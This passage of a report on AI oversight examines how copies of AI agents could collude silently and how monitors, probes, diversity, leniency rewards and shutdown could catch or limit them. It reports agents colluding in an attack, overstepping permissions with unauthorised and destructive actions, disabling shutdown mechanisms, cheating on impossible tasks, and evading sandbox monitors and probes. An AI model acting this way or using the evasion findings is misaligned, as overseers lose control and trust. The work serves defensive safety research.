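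The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. This last result is the most worrying for an overseer, because a unanimous panel gives no sign that its answer needs checking.

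Using monitors from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each monitor's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. A company choosing a second monitor may therefore gain more from one that makes fewer errors than from one that makes different errors from the first.

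The measurements agree with the formula. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both probes still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for models from the same family. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Using probes instead of written answers lowered the rate of shared mistakes from about 13% to 9%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated.

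Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent make mostly this kind of error.

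All these studies measured honest mistakes on questions with known answers. A monitor reading an agent's records might share more or fewer of the agent's errors than these studies found. It might also recognise misconduct and decide not to report it, in which case improving its accuracy would not make it safer.

### What it took to investigate one coalition

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident offers a rare measure of how much work a large coalition creates for its overseers. Wijk and two colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and each return visit led them to revise their findings substantially. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had been only one million tokens, one person reading full time would have needed about 34 years to read them all. The message board dump contained another 1.2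 million entries.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading for the investigators, using about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. The reports were hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. Short passages from the transcripts often made no sense without a lot of context.

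The AI analysts made errors that the investigators were slow to notice, and the investigators expect that others remain. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. Because the analysts ran on the same model that had taken part in the attack, the investigators worried that reading about collusion might make it more likely to collude. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

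This was also an easier task than oversight usually is. The attack was over, the investigators knew which agents had taken part, and the agents had described what they were doing in written messages and reasoning. OpenAI gave the investigators the records and computing credit, and raised its usual limits on how fast they could use the model. They could not have worked at this scale without that help from the company they were investigating.

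## Detecting coordination that leaves no messages

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written to one another. If agents exchange nothing, overseers must infer coordination from behaviour, but copies of a model also behave alike for innocent reasons. Ballestero and colleagues found that two copies match far more often than two people do, even when the copies have no reason to match. An overseer who judged copies by human standards would therefore suspect every group of them.

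To find a coalition, a detector has to distinguish agents that share an aim from agents that are merely similar. In those tests, copies matched 58% of the time without trying and 72% when trying. Telling the two rates apart takes about 100 separate pairs of copies, if the overseer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the difference. Even then, the overseer would learn only that the copies were trying to match, which agents on a shared project often should do.

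### Comparing a group with independent agents

Group-level analysis starts from records of what many agents did. The analyst calculates how often the agents' choices would match if each agent chose independently, and investigates when the recorded choices match much more often than that.

Suppose a company has two agents separately review 1,000 faulty pieces of code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both agents should catch 81% of the faults and both should miss 1%, so their verdicts should match 82% of the time. The company finds that both missed 40 faults instead of the expected 10, which raises the matching rate to 88%. So many joint misses would almost never occur by chance.

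This shows that the agents' misses are not independent, but the agents may not be colluding. Suppose one fault in five is hard, and each agent misses 44% of the hard faults and 1.5% of the rest. Each agent still misses 10% overall, but two agents that never considered each other would both miss about 39 of every 1,000 faults, so differences in difficulty could explain nearly all the apparent evidence of collusion.

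The company could measure how hard each fault is to find by testing whether fresh copies of the model catch it. But if training has disposed the model to overlook certain faults, the fresh copies will overlook them too, and those faults will look hard to find. Reviewers running on another model would avoid this problem, although they may find different faults hard.

A monitor can also accumulate evidence over time. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a running score that starts at 1. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the score by how much likelier that observation is if the agents are colluding than if they are not. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it watches. Suppose collusion in the example would raise the rate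 of joint misses from 1% to 4%. Each joint miss then multiplies the score by 4, and any other result multiplies it by about 0.97. With colluding agents, the score would typically reach 100 after about 180 faults. The guarantee depends on innocent agents having a joint-miss rate of 1%, and the hard part is getting that rate right. Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of this method to later work.

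To find out which agents are involved, overseers cannot check every possible coalition among 1,200 agents. A method called a scan statistic avoids most of the work if each agent already has a suspicion score. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use one that compares a suspected group of k agents with the other n − k:

S = (average score of the group − average score of the rest) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

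The most suspicious group of any given size contains the agents with the highest scores, so the monitor can sort the agents by score and test only 1,199 groups. Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1. S is 2.0 for the first agent alone, 2.9 for the first two and 2.2 for the first three, so the monitor flags the first two.

The shortcut fails if the members divide the work so that no agent looks suspicious on its own. It also fails if every copy has the same unwanted aim, because it needs some honest agents for comparison.

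Group-level analysis does not require agents to write down their reasoning, but without that record, investigators who follow up an alarm will find it harder to rule out an innocent explanation. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could help overseers, because if copies behave well only in tests, their conduct at work will look more unusual against a baseline from those tests.

### Changing what agents know about one another

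In a controlled variation, overseers run the same tasks many times and change only what the agents know about their peers. They might tell some reviewers that the second reviewer is a copy and others that it is a person. Assigning the faults at random gives both groups about the same share of hard ones. If both reviewers missed 40 faults in 1,000 when the agents expected a copy but 15 in 1,000 when they expected a person, difficulty could not explain the change.

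In the peer-preservation experiments, knowing of a peer raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of disabling its own shutdown mechanism from 1% to 31%. Twenty trials in which the model knows of a peer and twenty in which it doesn't would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, overseers would need nearly 800 trials of each kind.

Controlled variation of what agents believe about their peers can find agents that rely on one another, but it may miss a coalition whose members just want the same thing. For example, copies that overlook a fault because of a shared disposition may do so whatever they believe about their peers. A change in behaviour also does not prove that the agents have a bad aim. GPT-5.2 played the game with the light differently when it believed that its partner was a copy, but the result was only worse teamwork.

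Small changes in wording can also alter a model's choices, so overseers need to try several versions of each instruction. Mohsin and Rahman wrote five versions of every instruction in their experiments and tested their detectors only on wordings they had kept out of the training data.

Agents' suspicion that they are being tested is a bigger problem for this method than for group-level analysis, because overseers have to set up the situations. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An agent that doubts what it has been told about its peers may behave well in both versions of the experiment. Overseers could use training to plant the belief about peers, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader, but this changes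 the model they want to study.

### Reading agents' written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another model can search this text for references to peers, such as a remark that the other copies probably won't report the fault either. Unlike the previous two methods, this can reveal why an agent made its choice. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning showed that most of them joined the attack to learn about a scorer.

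*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better in practical settings when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as models change.

The method fails if a model can reach its decision without writing the reasoning down, or can leave out the revealing part. OpenAI's early tests of the second ability were reassuring, because models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed and got worse when they thought for longer.

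The newer results are less encouraging. In the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures for three tests:

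- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones. They still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without instructions.
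- **Avoiding a monitor that sees only actions.** Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was also a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result still matters for group-level analysis, because that analysis depends on records of actions and cannot use evidence that an agent has kept out of them.

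*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. But they come partly from the same things developers do to make models more capable, and Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

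Silent coordination may need very little reasoning. Concluding "My copies will see this fault and leave it too" takes much less reasoning than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a recent model could probably do it without writing anything. An agent that acts from a shared disposition may not think about its peers at all. In both cases, a monitor that searched for references to peers would find nothing. An agent that suspected it was being tested might also write something harmless to satisfy the reader.

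### Looking inside several agents at once

A model's internal activity may reveal collusion that its text does not. Rose and colleagues trained probes to recognise the activity of colluding agents, then combined the probes' readings from every agent in a group.

The probe's training data came from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Four agents running on the same model discussed two options and voted. In the colluding runs, two of them first used a private channel to plan how to push the worse option. The probe learned to distinguish the colluding agents' activity from that of the honest agents, and gave each agent a score.

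The researchers combined the scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score in the group or comparing the two highest with the two lowest. Another method ignored the scores and measured how similar the agents' internal activity was. No method is known to be best for every coalition, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one stands out.

Rose and colleagues then tried the probes on new situations without retraining them. Seventy-two runs covered six kinds of task, including sabotaging a code review, manipulating a share price and slanting a news story. Another 40 runs used blackjack. In the colluding games, one agent counted cards and told its partner when to bet more, using ordinary table talk as a code they had agreed beforehand.

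The results below give the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Each figure is for the best of five methods:

| Model | Committees | Six new kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

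The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversation did not work. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. Given a few examples, a Claude Sonnet judge caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

An overseer would do worse than the table suggests, though, because the best method varied and the overseer would have to choose one in advance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods scored between 0.40 and 0.99 on blackjack. A method with a high score can also miss most colluding runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the six new kinds of task, with a limit of 1% false alarms, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of the colluding runs.

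Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, the best score on the new kinds of task was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded, though blackjack scores stayed close to 1. These groups were still small compared with a real organisation, which might have hundreds of agents.

The probes were also weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, pairs of agents checked each other's work over ten rounds, but a fault in the set-up kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds contained any written sign of collusion. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had colluded or just judged badly. Group-level analysis has the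 same difficulty with shared mistakes.

All these methods need access to the models' internal activity. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone who runs an openly available model has it too. A company that rents a closed model over the internet would have to rely on the provider to run the probes.

### What the probes detect

In the Oxford committees, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The Oxford type of probe failed to distinguish these agents from colluders, scoring 0.46.

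They then trained a probe with the refusers among its honest examples, and at first it separated the refusers from the colluders perfectly. When they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the score fell to 0.61, so the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction.

To find the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices distinguished joiners from refusers in new scenarios with a score of 0.98. It still scored 0.73 on colluders and refusers after the instruction was gone. But with false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 45% of attempts to collude.

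Agents in a silent coalition may have no instruction to collude, so another of their experiments is more relevant. Mohsin and Rahman trained some copies on the replies of earlier colluders, with the instructions removed. In a pilot, these copies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, although their prompts didn't mention collusion. The first probe distinguished them almost perfectly from copies trained on honest replies, scoring 0.995.

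Turning this into an alarm was harder. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, the first probe flagged every run with the trained-in aim, but also 21% of runs with honestly trained copies and 28% of runs with the original model. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the aim. The overseers would need to reset the threshold using agents they knew to be honest, and they might have none if every copy came from the same training.

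Probes do not rely on what agents write, so they are less likely than a text-reading monitor to fail when agents leave their reasoning unwritten. In 57% of the instructed committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. A monitor that knew every member's public position caught none of these attempts, while the first probe caught 77%. However, much of the probe's success came from detecting the instruction.

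Agents that know about a probe can make it less effective. When Mohsin and Rahman told every agent that a probe was reading its internal activity, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the probe, it fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general fall in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Agents trained to evade a probe might be better at it.

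### Silent agents and talking agents

Researchers have tried three of these methods on agents that could not exchange messages. Ballestero and colleagues used group-level analysis, while Hayler and colleagues used controlled variation and read the agents' reasoning. But the agents were playing games described in their instructions and had nothing to hide from an overseer.

The interpretability experiments have the opposite limitation, because their agents had harmful aims but could communicate. Mohsin and Rahman gave groups of colluders a private channel. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication, either direct or through observing what others have done, so their benchmark leaves out agents that act together without any contact.

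One of Mohsin and Rahman's results comes closer to a silent coalition. They looked separately at 133 messages that the copies with the trained-in aim wrote before anyone had argued for the worse option, in public or in private. The first probe still scored 0.97 against honestly trained copies. The probe trained on decisions scored 0.67, which could have been chance. This suggests that a shared aim can be detected inside agents before they express it to one another. But the first probe may have detected some other trace of the colluders' replies that the copies had learned from, and the test covered only ten scenarios.

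## Preventing a coalition and stopping one that has formed

Overseers can make a silent coalition harder to form and limit the harm it does, even if they might not detect it. A coalition is dangerous only if its members' choices match, they share an aim that the overseers would reject, and oversight fails. In principle, removing any one of these conditions prevents the danger.

### Using different models

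Copies of a model make matching choices because they have the same weights, so one remedy is to use several different models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that operators can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent AI systems, if those systems only answer questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* quotes his explanation that collusion gets harder as the parties' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Auditors, competitors, specialists and red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) have different reasons to expose a lie.

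For example, suppose a false answer gets through only if all ten reviewers go along with it, each with probability 0.3. If the reviewers decide independently, the answer gets through about six times in a million. If they are copies of three models and all copies of a model decide alike, it gets through 2.7% of the time. If they are all copies of one model, it gets through 30% of the time.

Critics doubt that operators can find ten reviewers that differ so much. Developers build nearly all leading models by training large neural networks on much the same text, even though many kinds of mind may be possible. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to share wrong answers, even when they come from different companies. Critics also consider the argument weakest with only two systems, as in a debate, because each needs to count on only one other. Working agents have tools,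 memory and long tasks, so they have more opportunities to help one another than systems that only answer questions.

In the experiments described earlier, using different models made matching page titles rare but did little to reduce shared mistakes. A second model may therefore disrupt an arbitrary convention, such as where to leave a note, but still make the same mistakes as the first.

Diversity can also mean using a weaker model. Suppose a company's best model catches 90% of sabotage when it reviews honestly, but its copies may share a disposition to let one another's sabotage pass. A second model catches only 80% but doesn't have that disposition. The second model catches more on average only if the chance that the first has the disposition is above one in nine. But the average leaves out how the misses are distributed. The second model's would be scattered, while the first model would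 miss everything in the case that overseers fear most.

The company may also understand the second model less well. If it rents that model from another developer, it cannot look at the model's internal activity without the developer's help.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a more ambitious proposal. The researchers argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should instead manage misalignment through a diverse ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. Even if they are right that perfect alignment is impossible, the systems might not correct one another in people's favour. Researchers have tested mixed groups of models on honest mistakes, but using diversity to prevent collusion against overseers is still a proposal.

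### Varying what instances know

Operators can also limit what each agent knows about the others. An agent that does not know it has copies has less reason to count on them. Withholding this information might work even on real copies, because a model's beliefs about the other player seem to matter more than whether the two are the same.

Another option is to give copies prompts that differ in wording, examples or background information. In Tan and colleagues' quiz game, varied prompts would probably have spread the copies over more page titles.

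Both methods can interfere with useful teamwork, because copies need shared labels and rules to divide up a job. A company could tell agents about the other agents on the same job but not about those on other jobs. Agents may still work out that others exist, as the founder of the July message board did by noticing how many agents were using the package store.

Lying to agents about their copies is riskier than telling them nothing, because an agent that discovers the lie has less reason to believe the company later, including when the company promises to reward it for reporting misconduct. Using agents' beliefs about their copies as a safeguard is still only a proposal.

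### Limiting shared systems

Separating agents' tools and files limits how far a rare habit can spread. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and one in 1,000 leaves a note for others, which makes about 20 notes. If all the agents share one file store, every agent can find the notes. If each group of ten has its own store, at most about 180 other agents can find one.

OpenAI's first attempt at this was too narrow. Many of its test runs had shared a login for the package store, and in early July the company stopped giving it to new runs. Within days, agents were leaving notes in the rebuilt store without logging in.

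The company has since changed the design of its research systems. According to OpenAI, untrusted code from high-risk models must run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure does not let the code escape. Engineers are isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. The new rules also forbid high-risk work from reaching the internet through another system that has access. Some of these controls were in use by late August 2026, and engineers were still adding others.

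Even perfect isolation would not stop a thousand copies from overlooking the same fault.

### Training agents to refuse

To remove a common aim, developers have to change what agents are inclined to do. In the July attack, a peer easily overrode one agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

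In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers. However, it was already adding many of its alignment advances to its next models.

Some agents refused without this training. A few read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. According to OpenAI, some took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data. Their aim was better than the coalition's, but an agent that resists a coalition this way is also acting without permission. Overseers would usually prefer it to stop and tell them.

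#### Letting agents give up

Much of the agents' motive in July came from tasks that nobody had ever solved. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for success and 0 for anything else. On an impossible task, an agent can score only by cheating, so any chance that cheating will work makes it worth trying. If the grader instead gives 0.3 points for stopping, and cheating works 20% of the time, stopping is the better choice.

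With a fixed reward for stopping, an agent with a 25% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better to stop, so the grader has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Developers can also try to keep unwanted aims from entering training. OpenAI is strengthening its filters for text written by other models. These filters may miss traits that leave no visible sign in the text, like the preference for owls described earlier.

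### Rewarding agents that report

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies since the 1980s. An owner pays a supervisor to check a worker, but the worker may offer the supervisor a favour to keep quiet. A contract is collusion-proof if the supervisor earns at least as much by reporting honestly as by accepting any offer the worker could make. Suppose a worker gains 10 by hiding a fault, and half the value of any favour is lost because the two must deal in secret. The worker can then offer a favour worth at most 5 to the supervisor, so a reward of more than 5 for reporting the fault makes collusion unprofitable.

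An agent that shares a coalition's aim will refrain from acting with it only if the reward for doing so is worth more to the agent than the aim is. A small reward may not be enough, even though agents that exchange nothing cannot offer one another favours, because such an agent does not need a bribe to take part.

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to break up cartels. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose an AI coalition's success is worth 6 to each member, and retraining costs each member 10 if the overseers find out. The overseers have a 20% chance of discovering the coalition without help. If nobody reports, a member can expect 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10, or 2.8. With leniency for the first informer, the choices are:

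| What the member does now | Nobody else will report | Another member is about to report |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2.8 | −10 |
| Reports | 0 | 0 |

A member does better by reporting once the chance that another member is about to report exceeds 2.8/12.8, or about 22%. Five other members are enough to pass that threshold if each has an independent 5% chance of reporting. Leniency can therefore break up a coalition without paying anyone, as long as the members distrust one another.

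Leniency for only the first informer could fail completely against copies. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the others' choices will expect them to stay silent if it does, so it values silence at 2.8. If it reports, it expects all six members to report at once. Only one can be first, and the other five lose 10 each. If the first informer is spared and also gets a reward of R, reporting is worth (R − 50)/6 on average, which is more than 2.8 only if R is above about 67. If the overseers spare and reward every informer, a reward of just over 2.8 each is enough. Overseers who suspect a coalition of copies should therefore not limit leniency to the first informer.

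Generous rewards could lead an agent to invent a coalition, or start a real one, in order to report it. Staff would have to confirm each report before rewarding it.

#### Whether a reward would move an AI agent

The calculation assumes that agents care about what overseers can give them. A company could offer a higher score, a larger computing budget or a promise to keep a model in service. An instance that cares only about its current task may value the score and ignore the promise, while an agent that wants a distant outcome may do the opposite.

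Evidence from related cases is mixed. Some of the models Højmark and colleagues tested did what they thought a grader rewarded, and Garra's pricing agents responded more to a penalty than to a warning. But some of the July agents gave up chances at their own tasks to help others. Nobody had offered those agents a reward for reporting, so we can't tell from their silence how they would have responded to one.

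Rewards given during training change the weights, so later copies may report out of habit, whether or not they expect to gain. Such a habit may be more dependable than bargaining with each agent, but it might not carry over to situations unlike the training. Agents also need somewhere to send a report, and some of the July agents saw no easy way to contact anyone. Governments already use leniency against human cartels, but using it against AI coalitions remains a proposal.

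### Limiting what a group can do

Overseers can reduce the harm from a coalition without knowing what its members want. They usually start by giving each agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that repairs billing software needs permission to change that software but not the records of its own activity.

Narrow permissions limit one agent much more than a group. If each of 100 agents can change a different system, together they can change 100 systems. A rule that two agents must approve a risky change adds little protection if the second is a copy of the first. Overseers therefore have to consider the combined permissions of agents that might act together, such as all the copies of one model. Companies widely use narrow permissions for people and software, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has reduced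 standing privileges in its research systems.

#### Identifiers and records

To find out which agent did what, overseers need an identifier for each agent and a record of its actions. This is difficult when agents share a login, as they did for OpenAI's package store, because a record of what one login did cannot by itself distinguish between thousands of agents. The names the agents chose for themselves were also unreliable.

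*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents, much as the web relies on common security protocols. These systems would link actions to particular agents and the people responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Such a link would help an investigator trace a coalition after one member was caught, but it would not show that two agents with separate records had the same aim.

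*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that very general abilities may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, so developers should test groups as well as single agents. It proposes that agents trade services inside a controlled market with limited connections to the outside economy. Records, reputations and automatic halts, like those that stop stock trading during a crash, would limit the damage from a bad interaction.

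Such a market suits agents that need to exchange things. But a silent coalition might never make a suspicious transaction, and copies could all have good reputations until they misbehaved. Both papers describe proposed designs that companies have not tested against a coalition.

#### Numbers and speed

A limit on how many agents can run, or how fast they can act, gives people more time to respond. A coalition that doubled in size every ten minutes would be 64 times as large after an hour. If a limit on starting agents or joining projects lengthened the doubling time to 30 minutes, the coalition would be only four times as large after an hour.

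OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying, and staff may take another 30 minutes to check whether the alert is false. That is slow compared with the agents' six-minute deadline in July. But OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would not have mattered in that case. It could matter if agents planned their actions in advance and then took them all at once.

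Limits on speed are common in ordinary software. They are less useful against a coalition if each member needs only to take one harmful action or leave something undone.

#### Approval for irreversible acts

Human approval makes most sense for actions that people cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a record or sending money abroad. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents took a million actions a day. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible and each approval takes ten minutes, two people can handle the approvals. If one in 100 is irreversible, the company needs more than 200 people. The company can reduce that number by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping backups.

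Blocking an action is stronger than asking an agent to reconsider it, but Anto and Vazquez found that which works better depends on the model. OpenAI offers customers of its coding product a compromise called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. A coalition might avoid this check by dividing a harmful act into steps that need no approval, or by doing nothing when it should act.

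### Stopping one agent and stopping a group

To stop one misbehaving agent, staff end its run. A coalition can survive the loss of any particular member, so staff have to stop enough members that the rest cannot continue. Suppose a stop command has an independent 1% chance of failing on each of 1,000 instances. About ten will still be running, and the chance that all of them have stopped is below 0.01%. Staff can avoid having to stop each instance separately by cutting off the servers that run the model, because every instance depends on them. That works only if no copies of the weights are running elsewhere.

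Chin and colleagues point out that even a powerful enough intervention can fail if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. If staff stop a coalition's members one by one, those still running may notice and respond.

Staff must also deal with what the agents leave behind. In July, keys from earlier runs helped later agents regain control of the package store. If the model's weights caused the problem, restarting the agents with the same weights may bring it back. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind it.

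Before that, OpenAI had taken several hours to begin stopping a single test. A monitoring alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders started to end the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained some of their deepest access to the company's research systems. OpenAI did not finish blocking new runs until 20 July.

Since then, OpenAI has changed how it handles such alerts. These were the main steps in late August 2026:

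| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitor the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, in all training and tests that use tools | Required |
| Page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In use |
| Pause the activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
| Define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | In development |
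| End a test automatically if the staff on call do not respond | In development |
| Halt all agents of one type, or all agents on one task, across the company | In development |
| Shut down severe cases without waiting for a person | Long-term goal |

The escalation rules and the halting tool are the most relevant to a coalition. If the rules had treated unauthorised coordination as a reason to escalate, it would have been harder for staff to let the test continue in June. The halting tool would let staff stop a suspicious group before they knew which of its agents belonged to the coalition.

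Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI described the shutdown work to two members of Congress on 2 September but did not provide the July logs. Representative Casar, one of the two, complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as open as Congress had asked. Without the logs, outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own tests to judge whether the new procedures would have worked.

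### What a broad shutdown costs

A broad shutdown stops many harmless agents along with the harmful ones. Right after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work one workload at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

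These were setbacks to research, and OpenAI reports that the incident itself did not affect the availability of its products. A hospital or bank that had handed daily work to agents could harm its patients or customers by stopping all the agents. It would need people or simpler software to take over, and would need to practise the switch before an emergency.

The cost also affects how strong the evidence must be. Suppose stopping a company's agents for a day costs 1, and failing to stop a real coalition costs 200. A shutdown is then worthwhile whenever the chance that an alert is genuine exceeds 0.5%. In the earlier example, slightly less than 1% of the monitor's roughly 1,000 daily alerts were genuine, so the company would have to shut everything down at every alert.

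A practical system therefore needs less disruptive responses, such as pausing one agent while another monitor checks the evidence. OpenAI monitors its models in similar stages. Quick detectors check the model's internal activity at every step, and automated investigators that use more computing power examine whatever the detectors flag. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

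### What governments require

Most current rules apply to a developer or a model, not to a group of agents. According to Constantin, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. In effect, it can stop every copy on sale there. But most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so a market withdrawal would not have stopped them.

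The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which addresses the problem more directly. It lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the traits that developers should consider when they look for serious risks, but it does not specify how to test for a coalition or stop one. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

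Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents that includes work on their security and identity. Common identifiers would help most when agents from several companies interact, because no single overseer can then keep all the records.

Governments' own use of agents is even less regulated. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported in July that there were no clear rules on the safeguards governments need when they give agents access to sensitive military and intelligence systems.

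### How much safety depends on limited ability

If today's agents rarely cause catastrophic harm, it may be because safeguards stop them or they are not yet capable enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both explanations. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' aims and the measures that would limit the damage.

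The report rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as likely to be mitigated in its main internal scenarios. It lowers that rating to "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. Pervasive misalignment is more dangerous in a large group of copies, because they could all have the same unwanted aim at the same time and form a coalition.

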